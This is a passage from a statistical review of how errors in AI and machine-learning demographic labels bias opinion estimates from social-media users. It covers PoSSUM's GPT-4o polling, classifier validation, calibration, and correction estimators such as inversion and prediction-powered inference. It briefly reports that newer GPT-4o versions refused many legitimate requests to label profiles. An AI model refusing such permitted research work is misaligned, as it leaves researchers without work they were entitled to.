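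This would be the most damaging kind of opinion-dependent error, but there are two other possible explanations. GPT-4o may have correctly labelled these users as Hispanic and wrongly predicted that they would vote for Harris. Or Hispanic people who post on X may have shifted less than other Hispanic voters. Neither of these involves a wrong demographic label, as the first explanation does, and the poll's results would look the same under all three.

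The miss among graduates came after Cerina left education out of the quotas and the regression and relied on income instead. In a trial run, GPT-4o had seemed to exaggerate the link between having no degree and supporting Trump. Cerina later regretted not having compared the two variables properly. Neither was a safe choice on the evidence from 2020. GPT-3.5-turbo and the crowd workers had their lowest agreement score on education, and the make-up of the sample shifted most between them on income.

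### How much of the poll was guesswork

PoSSUM required GPT-4o to give every label a speculation score, from 0 for a clear statement in the user's data to 100 for no relevant information. Of the 4,982 users in the five polls, 2,814 (56%) had a score above 80 for at least one attribute that the regression needed, meaning that GPT-4o rated the user's data as almost uninformative about some part of the stratum or the vote.

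Removing these users made the state estimates considerably worse, and Cerina concludes that the guesses contained useful information. Some of the decline was due to the smaller sample, since only 377 users remained in the last poll. Removal also lowered the bias against Trump, so the guesses had contributed to that bias.

If the guesses did help, the information may not have come from the users. A model trained on years of American polling can choose a plausible vote for a white man in Ohio without reading his posts. A poll built on such guesses partly reproduces older polls, and would do badly where opinion has changed since the training data ended. Consistent with this, PoSSUM overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3 points when all five polls were pooled. Cerina lists outdated training data as one possible cause, because minor candidates looked competitive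 in October 2023. Cerina also concedes that GPT-4o might have produced similar results from a list of demographic profiles, without any data from X.

Cerina did not compare PoSSUM's demographic labels with what users said about themselves. *PoSSUM* relies on Cerina's earlier study with Duch for the claim that language models can infer such attributes, but that study compared a different model with crowd workers. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, GPT-4o did fairly well against self-reports, but the test used a very broad age band and did not cover ethnicity.

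Cerina proposes linking survey answers to respondents' accounts to measure how often the model puts people in the wrong stratum and whether these errors depend on their vote. This could not fully settle what happened in 2024, because OpenAI has since changed GPT-4o and a later model's training data may include the 2024 result. Newer versions of GPT-4o also refused so many requests to label profiles that Cerina kept the May 2024 version for the whole campaign.

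## How should a classifier be tested before its labels are used as strata?

Researchers need to know whom the classifier mislabels or leaves out, and whether those people's opinions differ from those of others in their group. A single accuracy figure does not show this. In the example with two age groups, the classifier always labelled 84% of users correctly, but the estimate ranged from 55% to 64% depending on which old users it mislabelled. Researchers could check for such errors with a sample of users whose true stratum and opinion are both known, which Cerina's proposal to link survey answers to accounts would produce.

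### Where the true labels come from

The easiest source of test labels is what users write about themselves. O'Connor and her colleagues built software that found a stated age for 54% of about 246,000 users. But they warn that younger people are more likely to state their age, and that people in some occupations or age groups may be more likely to declare pronouns. A researcher who tests only on such users learns little about how well the classifier works for older people who never mention their age. The researcher also has to hide these statements from the classifier, as M3's developers did.

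Annotators can label any user, but their mistakes follow stereotypes. *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text* (Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) compared users' self-reported gender or age with the guesses of paid annotators who saw 20 tweets by each user. The majority of nine annotators was right about gender for 86% of 2,607 users. Annotators tended to underestimate the ages of older users. Users who wrote about politics were more likely to be labelled male than others of the same gender, and annotators guessed that they were older than others of the same age. This bias is a problem for opinion research, which often selects people because they post about politics.

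As with M3, a classifier seems more accurate than it is if it makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled its test data. In *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) ran an online game in which players guessed the sex of 200 Dutch Twitter users from their tweets. They checked the guesses against labels from annotators who could also look at the users' profiles on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. The majority of players guessed wrong for 32 users, and a text classifier was also wrong about 21 of those 32. The classifier agreed with the players 74% of the time but was right only 69% of the time.

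Voter records provide true ages for far more people. *Pandemics, Protests, and Publics* (Shugars, Gitomer and colleagues, 2021) describes the US panel that Hughes and colleagues compared with surveyed Twitter users. The team started with 290 million profiles active between 2014 and 2017 and looked for exact matches to the full names of registered voters. They generally accepted a match only if exactly one profile fitted the voter's name, city and state. The resulting panel has 1.6 million users, about 3% of US adults on Twitter.

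This panel heavily underrepresents Asian users, slightly underrepresents Hispanic users, and contains no non-voters. Everyone in it uses a real name, so a name classifier will appear more accurate on the panel than on a random sample. The records give age and gender in every state, but a data vendor inferred race where the state did not record it. The researchers also used the vendor's guess for party. The vendor's race labels matched the self-reports of 182 panel members only 85% of the time.

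The remaining option is to ask survey respondents for their account handles. This also gives a measure of opinion that does not come from posts. Pew Research Center's *How we created a representative sample of adult Twitter users* (2022) reports that 41% of the Twitter users in its panel gave a valid handle. Democrats, graduates, and white and Hispanic users were more willing to do so, and the youngest and oldest users less willing. After weighting, those who gave handles resembled all Twitter users on most questions, but 64% said their profile was public, compared with 53% of all users. This gap matters less for a study of public posts, which excludes private accounts.

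Some survey respondents give wrong handles. In *Sociodemographics and Transdiagnostic Mental Health Symptoms in SOCIAL*, 52% of 1,123 respondents gave valid handles, 31% gave invalid ones and 17% gave handles of accounts that looked like bots. If a respondent makes up a handle that belongs to a stranger, the stranger's profile is matched with the respondent's age, and a correct label looks like an error. Pew Research Center removed a few handles because the account did not fit the respondent's characteristics. If this kind of check is too strict, it would remove the people a classifier mislabels.

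Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, linked two national surveys, one on gun ownership and one on COVID-19 vaccination, to respondents' X accounts. In the gun ownership survey, 661 of 2,563 respondents agreed to the link, and 541 remained after the researchers removed inactive users and incomplete answers. In the vaccination survey, 689 of 9,544 agreed and 473 remained. The best of three gender classifiers correctly labeled 81% of the first group and 79% of the second. Wang and Singh conclude that inferred gender is good enough to reduce gender bias in a program that predicts such answers. A researcher needs linked data like theirs to test whether the labels are also good enough for weighting, which their study does not show.

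### How researchers have validated their labels

Most researchers who used existing classifiers did not test them on their own users. O'Connor and colleagues describe 23 such studies, and by their account only about seven measured accuracy on their own data. The others gave no figures, repeated the developers' published figures or reported the software's confidence threshold. In four further studies, researchers looked up names in a dictionary they had compiled themselves and reported no accuracy figures.

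Most of the seven studies used annotators' judgements or profile descriptions as the truth. One used survey-reported gender and found an F1 score of 0.87 for women and 0.77 for men. In another, Yildiz and colleagues looked people up on LinkedIn and electoral rolls.

A classifier's published scores do not reliably hold on new data. When one team in the review tried its models on a second dataset, all but two did worse. Other researchers can rarely repeat published tests, because only 8 of the 24 studies that labelled users by gender said their data were available, and only two provided a working link to the full dataset.

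### The confusion matrix and the people without a label

A classifier should first be tested by computing a confusion matrix on a random sample of the study's own users. O'Connor and colleagues found that some developers tested on artificially balanced data instead, which distorts the measured precision. In the two-group example, precision for old users would be 86% in a balanced sample instead of 60%.

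The researcher should make a separate matrix for each language, and for combinations such as older women, if the study compares or weights those groups. This takes many test users, because measuring a recall of 60% to within 5 percentage points requires about 370 members of the group. The researcher can find older users more easily by drawing extra test users from those labelled old, provided that the analysis then uses selection weights.

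Each matrix needs an extra column for users who get no label. In the study by Yildiz and colleagues, the face-analysis program Face++ correctly identified the gender of 88% of accounts with a usable picture, but only 45% of all accounts. O'Connor and colleagues cite an estimate that name matching leaves 52% of Twitter users unclassified. Coverage, the share of a true group that receives any label, can differ between groups. Even if every label is correct, a stratum's mean will be wrong if unlabeled users hold different opinions from the rest of their group, as with posts that a language filter drops.

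### Calibration and group shares

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the users to whom it gives an 80% probability of being old are old. Researchers who use class probabilities need to check this separately by language, gender and, if possible, opinion. Suppose that a classifier gives 500 English-speaking users and 100 Bosnian-speaking users a probability of about 80% of being old, and that 400 of the English speakers and 55 of the Bosnian speakers are old. Overall, 76% are old, which is close to 80%, but only 55% of the Bosnian speakers are. With 100 users, the margin of error is 8 to 10 points, so smaller discrepancies could be due to chance.

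Training on balanced data can make a classifier overestimate the probability that a user belongs to a rare group. Suppose young users outnumber old ones four to one on a platform, and a phrase is four times as common among old users. Someone who uses the phrase has a 50% probability of being old, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of young and old users would put it at 80%. Wang and colleagues trained M3 on extra copies of profiles from its two older age bands and on fewer profiles from its two younger ones, so its age probabilities need checking for this problem.

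The same test sample shows how far the share of users given each label is from the true share. If 20% of users are old but the classifier labels 30% as old, and half the population is old, each user labelled as old gets a weight of 1.67 instead of 2.5. The share can be correct even when many labels are wrong. In the Dutch game, 98 of the 200 users were men, and the players' majority also labelled 98 users as men, but 32 of its labels were wrong.

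Researchers without a test sample can compare the share of users in each inferred group with an outside survey. Barrie and Frey (2021), in *Faces in the crowd*, estimated the make-up of protest crowds from Twitter and checked the results for the 2017 Women's March in Washington against two surveys of people who were there. This comparison cannot separate wrong labels from differences between protesters who tweet and those who don't.

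### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

Researchers often report how well two annotators agree, or how well a classifier agrees with annotators, as Cohen's kappa. This score subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators sort 100 users by age:

| | B: under 65 | B: 65 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
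| A: under 65 | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A: 65 or over | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two annotators each put 94 of the 100 users in one age group and 6 in the other, and they agree on 92 users. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of users, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) = 0.29. If each annotator had put half the users in each group, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84. Kappas from samples with different age mixes are therefore not comparable.

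Neither number is enough here. The 92% hides that the annotators agreed on only 2 of the 10 users whom either of them thought was 65 or over, which the full table shows directly. This matters if those users get large weights. In the gender task that Flekova and colleagues set, the groups were nearly equal in size, so chance agreement was about 50%. Their annotators agreed 70% of the time, which gave a kappa of 0.40 on a version of the score for more than two annotators.

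### Do the errors depend on opinion?

The decisive test is whether the classifier's errors depend on people's opinions. In a linked sample, the researcher divides everyone who reported being old into supporters and opponents by their survey answers and compares the classifier's recall for the two groups. The researcher then does the same for the young. With more than two strata, the researcher should also compare which wrong strata supporters and opponents are assigned to.

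This comparison will be biased if, among people of the same age and opinion, those willing to share their handles are easier to label than those who aren't. This is plausible, since people who worry about privacy probably reveal less in their profiles. A difference in willingness between supporters and opponents doesn't itself bias the comparison, because the researcher measures recall separately for each group.

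The number of people needed from one true group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁)/f + r₂(1 − r₂)/(1 − f)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are recall for supporters and opponents, and f is the share of the group who are supporters. The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table applies this to the two-group example, where support is 40% among the old and 70% among the young:

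| True group | Difference in recall between supporters and opponents | Shift in the opinion estimate | People needed from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 points | 1.8 points | 190 |
| Old | 10 points | 0.9 points | 790 |
| Young | 10 points | 3.2 points | 440 |
| Young | 3 points | 0.9 points | 4,100 |

Errors among young users matter more in this example because young users outnumber old users four to one, and those the classifier mislabels end up in the small stratum of old users. Testing the classifier only on old users would miss these errors.

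Finding 790 old users requires a large survey. If a fifth of users are old, the researcher needs about 3,950 linked accounts. If 41% of users share a valid handle, the researcher must survey about 9,600 X users to get that many, and if 18% of adults use X, about 53,000 adults. Hughes and colleagues warn that surveys of conventional size are likely too small to study subgroups of Twitter users.

The vaccination survey that Wang and Singh linked included only 44 women and 29 men who were unwilling to be vaccinated. If a classifier labelled 79% of each gender correctly, a sample like this would reliably reveal a difference in recall between opinion groups only if it were at least about 19 points among women or 23 among men. A non-significant result would be weak evidence that errors are unrelated to opinion, so the researcher should report the confidence interval.

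Some states record party registration, so voter records offer a larger but less direct test. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* matched more than 30,000 Twitter users to voter records in five states and Washington, DC. A researcher could use a sample of this size to check whether age or gender errors differ between registered Democrats and Republicans. But party is only a rough guide to many opinions, and matching excludes most people. In Ohio, the researchers could match only 1,431 of 4,913 users.

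### How much could the estimate change?

Because the test sample is limited, it gives a range of plausible error rates. A sensitivity analysis shows how the opinion estimate changes across that range.

Suppose the researcher in the two-group example has labelled many thousands of users and found support of 67% among those labelled young and 52% among those labelled old. The researcher then surveys 400 users labelled young and 100 labelled old, and finds 40 wrong labels in each group. For every 1,000 users, this implies 80 old people in the young stratum and 80 young people in the old one, each with a margin of error of about 20 people. Support is 70% among the young people labelled old and 40% among the old people labelled young, a difference of 30 points with a margin of error of about 21 points.

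The researcher can now put the misplaced people back in their true groups on paper, recalculate each group's mean and weight the two means equally. The table shows the result for different error rates and opinions:

| Misplaced people in each stratum, per 1,000 users | Misplaced young 10 points more supportive than misplaced old | 30 points | 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58.4% | 56.1% | 53.9% |
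| 80 | 58.0% | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| 100 | 57.6% | 53.9% | 50.1% |

The calculation for the middle cell moves a net 80 × 30% = 24 supporters from the old stratum to the young one. This raises support among the young from 67% to 70% and lowers it among the old from 52% to 40%, which gives the true overall figure of 55%. The next two sections explain how to use test data for a formal correction.

The whole range lies below the original estimate of 59.5%, so that estimate was probably too high. The most extreme cells require both quantities to be near the edge of their ranges, which is unlikely. A full analysis would also vary the two numbers of misplaced people separately and include the sampling error of the opinion figures. Even without that, the range of 50% to 58% suggests that most people support the policy, though the majority may be small.

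## Can known error rates or class probabilities remove the bias?

Researchers who can't survey any of the users in their study may still know the classifier's error rates, because its developers or another team have tested it on other data. Many classifiers also supply class probabilities. Researchers can use either to correct an opinion estimate, but the two main corrections rest on opposite assumptions about users' opinions, and each can make the estimate worse when its assumption is false.

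### Correcting the size of each group

Statistical offices have a similar problem when they use classifiers to count things such as houses with solar panels in aerial photographs. Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, compared two ways of correcting such counts. The example with two age groups can illustrate both. In that example, 20% of users are old. The classifier labels 60% of old users and 10% of young users as old, so it labels 20% of all users as old.

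The misclassification estimator uses the shares of each true group that get the label:

true share old = (share labelled old − share of the young labelled old) / (share of the old labelled old − share of the young labelled old)

This gives (20% − 10%) / (60% − 10%) = 20%, which is correct.

The calibration estimator uses the shares of each labelled group who are truly old. In this example these happen to be the same numbers, 60% of users labelled old and 10% of those labelled young:

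true share old = share labelled old × 60% + share labelled young × 10%

This also gives 20%. But suppose the researcher applies these error rates to a second platform, where half the users are old and the classifier recognises each age group as well as before. It labels 35% of users old. The misclassification estimator correctly gives (35% − 10%) / 50% = 50%. The calibration estimator gives 27.5%, because it assumes that 60% of users labelled old are old, when on this platform 86% are.

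The misclassification estimator still works when group shares change if recall stays the same for each group, but the calibration estimator works only if precision stays the same. When recall is stable and the shares change, precision normally changes too. Meertens and colleagues show that the calibration estimator's error then grows in proportion to the change in shares, and that a larger test set doesn't reduce it. If a classifier recognises at most 90% of each group, the calibration estimator misses at least 36% of any change in the shares.

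They expect recall to be stable when group membership shapes the data the classifier uses, as a disease causes symptoms. Age similarly shapes names and biographies. But if older users write longer biographies on the second platform than on the first, recall will change and neither estimator will be right.

The calibration estimator still works better when the test set is a random sample of the users being studied, because its estimates vary less. In simulations by Meertens and colleagues, it also did better with a weak classifier, a test set of 50 and a group that made up only 5% of the population, however much the shares changed.

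Correcting the group shares isn't enough to remove the bias from an opinion estimate. In the example, the classifier's shares were already right, but the estimate was still 59.5% instead of 55%. Giorgi and colleagues' redistribution of predicted ages has the same limitation.

### Unmixing the opinions

In their earlier paper on web shops, Meertens and colleagues point out that the misclassification estimator works for any total, not just the number of cases. A researcher can therefore apply it to the number of supporters in each stratum.

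The 1,000 users include 640 supporters, 104 of them among the 200 users labelled old. A tenth of young users are wrongly labelled old. The researcher subtracts a tenth of all users, and a tenth of all supporters, from the old stratum:

| | Labelled old | A tenth of the whole sample | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Supporters | 104 | 64 | 40 |

The subtraction removes the equivalent of all the young people in the old stratum and a tenth of all old users. The remainder represents half of the old users (60% − 10%), 40% of whom support the policy. For the young stratum, the researcher subtracts 40% of the whole sample, because 40% of old users are labelled young. That leaves 400 users, of whom 280 (70%) support the policy. Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct figure of 55%.

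In general, if e is the share of the other group that wrongly gets a label:

group mean = (supporters with the label − e × all supporters) / (users with the label − e × all users)

This inversion assumes that mislabelled people hold the same opinions on average as the rest of their true group. The two variants of the example in which old supporters and old opponents are not equally easy to recognise show what happens otherwise:

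| Old users labelled correctly | Estimate without correction | Corrected support, young | Corrected support, old | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of supporters, 60% of opponents | 59.5% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| 30% of supporters, 80% of opponents | 55% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| 90% of supporters, 40% of opponents | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

In the middle row, the correction turns an accurate estimate into one that is 9 points too low, and in the bottom row it changes nothing. Weights fitted to the total population gave the same estimates, because they undo the labelling errors in the same way and depend on the same assumption.

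If the researcher knows the error rates separately for supporters and opponents, the inversion works in all three rows. In the middle row, 80 supporters are labelled old. The classifier labels 30% of old supporters and 10% of young ones as old, so the true number of old supporters is (80 − 64) / (30% − 10%) = 80. The same calculation for opponents gives (120 − 36) / (80% − 10%) = 120. Support among the old is therefore 80 out of 200, or 40%.

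Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes*, recommend this kind of separation for checking whether a program treats groups equally. For a program that approves loans, they would estimate the share of a group among approved applicants and among rejected ones, each with its own model, and then use Bayes' rule to calculate the group's approval rate. For opinions, the rule is:

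support in group = group's share of supporters × overall support / group's share of all users

In the example, 12.5% of supporters are old, so support among the old is 12.5% × 64% / 20% = 40%.

A researcher can estimate the separate error rates from people outside the study whose true ages are known and who have posted about the same policy. The researcher would run the study's opinion classifier on their posts and calculate recall for each measured opinion. Error rates from another topic may not apply, since posts about pensions reveal age in ways that posts about football don't.

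### Small mistakes in the error rates

The inversion is sensitive to the error rates it uses. Suppose a test had put recall for young users at 85% instead of the true 90%. The researcher would then subtract 15% of the whole sample from the old stratum, leaving 50 users, 8 of them supporters. Estimated support among the old would be 16% and the overall estimate 43%, much further from the truth than the uncorrected 59.5%. If the test had put recall at 95%, the overall estimate would be 59%.

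A mistake of 5 points is about the margin of error for a recall of 90% measured on 140 people. M3's accuracy on age varied so much between datasets that a figure taken from another dataset could be off by more than 5 points. A mistake in recall for the old matters less here. If the researcher believed it to be 70% instead of 60%, the estimate would be 54.4%. Recall for the young matters more because the young outnumber the old four to one, so a small error in the share of the young who are mislabelled moves many people into or out of the smaller old stratum.

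This problem gets worse as the classifier gets weaker. With a recall of 55% for both groups, the classifier would label 470 of the 1,000 users old. Subtracting 45% of the sample leaves 20, only a tenth of the number of old users. If chance added 20 users to those labelled old, the estimated number of old users would double. Meertens and colleagues show that the variance formula for the misclassification estimator of group shares divides by (recall₁ + recall₂ − 1)². This division multiplies the variance by 4 in the original example and by 100 when both recalls are 55%. When the two recalls add up to 100%, the label contains no information about age and the correction requires dividing by zero.

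Corrected estimates can even be impossible. Meertens and colleagues describe a classifier that flags 10 of 100 companies as web shops. A test on ten companies suggests that it misses 20% of web shops and wrongly flags 40% of other companies. The corrected number of web shops is (10 − 40) / (80% − 40%) = −75. Their Bayesian method restricts the error rates to rule out such results. On company tax returns, it was more accurate than the existing methods, but it can't make up for an unrepresentative test set.

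Real studies also have more than two strata. Li and colleagues note that with D strata, there are D × (D − 1) error rates to estimate. Eight strata would therefore require 56.

Li and colleagues found a way to estimate the error rates without a test sample when the outcome is a number, such as a company's turnover. For example, restaurants and beauty salons in the Netherlands have very different turnovers, so if many businesses labelled as salons have turnovers typical of restaurants, some of them are probably restaurants. The researchers modelled each type's turnover as a combination of bell curves and used an algorithm to find the error rates that best explained the data. They used the result to estimate the bias in the published totals, and usually came close to the true bias.

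This doesn't work for a single yes-or-no opinion. The data then consist of four counts, supporters and opponents under each of two age labels. These give only three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: the share of old users, the classifier's recall for each age group, and the level of support in each group. The method also assumes that labelling errors are unrelated to the outcome, which Li and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true.

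### Using class probabilities instead of labels

Chen and colleagues compared two ways of using class probabilities to measure differences between groups. The thresholded estimator gives people a hard label if their probability exceeds a threshold, drops everyone else, and takes the mean for each label. The weighted estimator keeps everyone and counts each person partly in every group:

weighted mean of a group = Σ (probability of belonging to the group × opinion) / Σ (probability of belonging to the group)

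In their loan example, the thresholded estimator measures a true gap of 40 points as 100. The weighted estimator counts each resident of the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of A and 0.3 of a member of B, and does the reverse in the poor one. This gives the correct approval rates of 70% and 30%.

The weighted estimator succeeds in the first example because the bank approves both groups at the same rate within each neighbourhood. In another of the paper's examples, the bank favours group B within each neighbourhood. It approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. The true overall gap is still 10 points in favour of A, because more of A live in the rich neighbourhood. The thresholded estimator puts this gap at 46 points and the weighted estimator puts it at 18.4.

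Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this error. In a large sample:

error in a group's weighted mean = −(average covariance between membership and opinion among people with the same profile) / group's share of the sample

A profile is the information the classifier uses, such as a neighbourhood or a name. With two groups, the covariance for a profile is p × (1 − p) × (mean opinion of members − mean opinion of others), where p is the probability of membership. The error is therefore large when many people have a membership probability near 50% and the groups disagree even among people with the same profile.

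The weighted estimator is unbiased if, among people with the same profile, true group membership is unrelated to the outcome. This can be exactly true when a program decides the outcome using only the profile, but it is much less plausible when the outcome is an opinion. A 25-year-old and a 70-year-old with similar names and biographies may disagree about pensions.

When Chen and colleagues analysed mortgage applications, again using neighbourhood as the profile, the two estimators erred in opposite directions. The thresholded estimator overstated the racial gap in approval rates, and the overstatement grew as the threshold rose. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The weighted estimator understated the gap, because most people lived in areas where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic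 neighbours.

### Two opposite assumptions

Class probabilities would not have helped in the original age example. Suppose the classifier gives the 800 users labelled young a 10% probability of being old and the other 200 a 60% probability. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The weighted estimator puts support at 65.5% among the young and 58% among the old, for an overall estimate of 61.75%, which is worse than the 59.5% from hard labels.

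This is because opinion in this example depends on age, not on the profile. Now suppose it depends only on the profile, with support at 76% among users who look young and 16% among those who look old, whatever their real age. The confusion matrix is unchanged. True support is still 70% among young users and 40% among old users, because most young users look young.

| What opinion depends on | Hard labels | Inversion | Weighted estimator | Truth |
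|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, not profile | 59.5% | 55% | 61.75% | 55% |
| Profile, not age | 46% | 28% | 55% | 55% |

Each correction is exact when its own assumption holds, but worse than no correction when the other's assumption holds instead. In the bottom row, the inversion estimates support among the old at −32%, which is impossible, so the researcher would at least see that something was wrong. Most real opinions probably depend on both age and things that show in a profile, so neither correction will be exact.

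*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested the two assumptions against each other on voter records from North Carolina, where voters report their race. It used surnames and addresses to estimate each voter's probability of belonging to each racial group, and these probabilities are generally well calibrated. The actual gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, but the weighted estimator gave 24.1. Calibrated probabilities did not remove the bias because Black and white voters with the same surname in the same area often belong to different parties.

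Their own method assumes instead that surname is unrelated to party among people of the same race who live in the same area. Each surname then provides an equation. If 60% of the people with a surname in an area are Black and 40% are white, their average outcome should be 0.6 times the Black average plus 0.4 times the white average. With thousands of surnames, an algorithm can find the group averages that fit best. This method put the difference at 48.5 points, removing about 80% of the error.

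The method extends the inversion from two labels to thousands of names. To apply it to first names and age or gender, researchers would have to assume that a name is unrelated to opinion among people of the same age, gender and place. Barberá's regression of support on class probabilities relied on a similar assumption. McCartan and colleagues warn that broad categories can violate the assumption. Among Asian Americans, for instance, the surname Gupta is associated with a higher income. First names also differ by ethnicity and class within an age group. The assumption is even harder to defend for biographies, because people use them to state their politics.

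### What poor calibration does

Chen and colleagues assume that the class probabilities are correct. If the probabilities are wrong, the weighted estimator can be biased even when its own assumption holds.

Suppose opinion depends only on the profile, as in the bottom row of the last table, but the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of young and old users. The classifier then gives users who look young a 31% probability of being old instead of 10%, and users who look old 86% instead of 60%. As a result, too many young-looking users count towards the old group, which raises that group's estimated support from 40% to 51%. The overall estimate is 62% instead of 55%.

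If the training data differs from the platform only in its age mix, the researcher can correct the probabilities without new labels. Fabris and colleagues describe a method that averages the probabilities to estimate the share of old users, adjusts every probability to fit that share, and repeats both steps until the estimate stops changing. In the example, the first average is 42% and the second 36%, and further rounds bring the estimate down to the correct 20%. Like the misclassification estimator, this method requires that old users on the platform resemble the old users in the training data.

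Fabris and colleagues compared estimators under five kinds of mismatch between training data and study data. Methods designed to estimate group shares measured gaps between groups more accurately than the thresholded and weighted estimators did.

### Estimating group shares without labelling anyone

Machine-learning researchers use the term "quantification" for estimating each group's share of a sample. It can protect users' privacy, because a method can estimate the share of women well without being able to identify which users are women. But opinion researchers can infer little about a group's views from its share of the sample. If 60% of users are women and 50% of all users support a policy, support among women could be anywhere from 17% to 83%.

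In *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025) tested quantification on Reddit, where most users give neither a real name nor a photograph. They collected more than 850,000 statements in which users gave their age, gender or US party, such as "F27" next to "I". They tried to infer these attributes from how often each user posted in the 10,000 most popular forums.

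The study compared two main approaches. Naive Bayes uses labelled users to estimate how common activity in each forum is among groups such as women and men, then combines the forums as if each were independent evidence. A widely used method by Waller and Anderson is based on embeddings, which represent each forum as a list of numbers calculated from which users it shares with other forums. It scores users by where their forums fall on a line between, for example, typically male and typically female forums.

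Naive Bayes was better at telling individuals apart. Given a random woman and a random man, it ranked them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 67% for embeddings. For people born before and after the median year, the figures were 74% and 63%. The researchers also estimated group shares in test samples, either by counting labels or by correcting the counts with a version of the misclassification estimator. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

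| Method | Birth year | Gender | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, labels counted | 19.5 | 48.1 | 25.7 |
| Embeddings, counts corrected | 19.2 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| Naive Bayes, counts corrected | 14.3 | 11.1 | 18.1 |

Naive Bayes clearly performed best, and the correction helped embeddings most on gender. But the remaining errors are large. The test samples had roughly the same make-up as the full data, in which no group was smaller than 44%. Guessing 50% every time would therefore probably have been more accurate than any of these methods. If women are half of both the sample and the population, and the estimate of their share of the sample is 11 points too low, a researcher would give each woman a weight of 1.28 instead of 1.

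The data are also limited for opinion research because Cinus and colleagues divided age only at the median birth year, which is too coarse for most weighting, and because all their test users had chosen to state the attribute. Naive Bayes also tends to be overconfident because it counts activity in related forums as separate evidence. The researchers recalibrated its probabilities with labelled users, which a study without such users can't do.

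To learn what each group thinks, a researcher could estimate the group's share of supporters and its share of opponents separately, as Fabris and colleagues do for loan decisions. This requires much smaller errors. In the age example, estimating that old people make up 17.5% of supporters instead of 12.5% would raise the estimate of old people's support from 40% to 48%. Error rates measured on all users may also not hold among supporters or opponents separately, because forum activity may be related to opinion as well as to age and gender.

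Pokhriyal, Valentino and Vosoughi (2023), in *Quantifying participation biases on social media*, estimated group shares without looking at profiles at all. They combined surveys, which show what each group thinks, with the overall opinion in tweets:

opinion on Twitter = Σ (group's share of those tweeting × group's opinion in surveys)

If surveys show 70% support among the young and 40% among the old, and support on the platform is 64%, then 80% of those posting must be young. With more groups, the researcher needs more survey questions. Pokhriyal and colleagues used eight questions about guns from 2019 polls, roughly 3 million tweets, and a statistical model that allows for errors in measuring opinion. They divided people into Democratic and Republican men and women.

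The researchers estimated that 59% of those tweeting about guns were Republicans and 53% were men, although only about 35% of US Twitter users were Republicans and half were men. In simulations, the estimated shares were typically within 3 or 4 points of the truth. An existing classifier labelled 57% of the same users as men, which also suggests that men were overrepresented. The researchers had no reliable way to check the party result.

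The method assumes that each group holds the same views on Twitter as in surveys. Suppose 80% of those posting are young, but support is 60% among young people who post and 70% among other young people. If support among older people is 40%, support on the platform will be 56%, and the method will estimate that only 53% of those posting are young. Similarly, the high share of Republicans could be due to supporters of gun rights in both parties tweeting more than others of the same party and gender. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because Pokhriyal and colleagues generated the simulated users' opinions from the survey figures.

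The method can show that a discussion attracts an unusual mix of people, and it gives researchers a figure to compare with a classifier's labels. But it can't reveal what any group thinks, because it takes group opinions as input. Weighting those opinions to the population would only reproduce the survey result.

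## What can a small sample with self-reported attributes correct?

The inversion and the weighted estimator each depend on an assumption about how opinion relates to labels. A researcher can avoid both assumptions by learning the true attributes of a random subset of the study's users, called a gold-standard sample. The researcher uses this sample to measure how far the wrong labels shift the estimate, then removes that error from the result for all users.

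Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, apply this idea to almost any statistic:

corrected estimate = estimate from labels, all users + (estimate from true attributes, gold-standard sample − estimate from labels, gold-standard sample)

The bracket compares two estimates for the same people, so it measures only the effect of the wrong labels. It requires no assumption about why the classifier erred. Even if the classifier recognises old opponents of a policy more easily than old supporters, a random sample will contain both groups in the right proportions.

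Machine-learning researchers call this approach prediction-powered inference (PPI). Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, proposed a close relative for social scientists, design-based supervised learning (DSL). It gives each member of the gold-standard sample an adjusted value:

adjusted value = predicted value + (true value − predicted value) / probability of selection

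Users outside the sample keep their predicted values. If the researcher selects 1% of users, each error found in the sample counts as 100 errors. Correction matters even when labels are fairly accurate. In a regression simulated by Egami and colleagues, labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They designed their correction method, DSL, for predicted outcomes, but the lecture slides *LLMs for Social Science* note that it also works for predictors.

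### The correction in the two-group example

For a post-stratified mean, the value is a user's opinion multiplied by the user's weight. In the example, each age group makes up half of the population, but 80% of users are young. A young user therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an old user a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The correction is

correction = average in gold-standard sample of (weight for true stratum − weight for labelled stratum) × opinion

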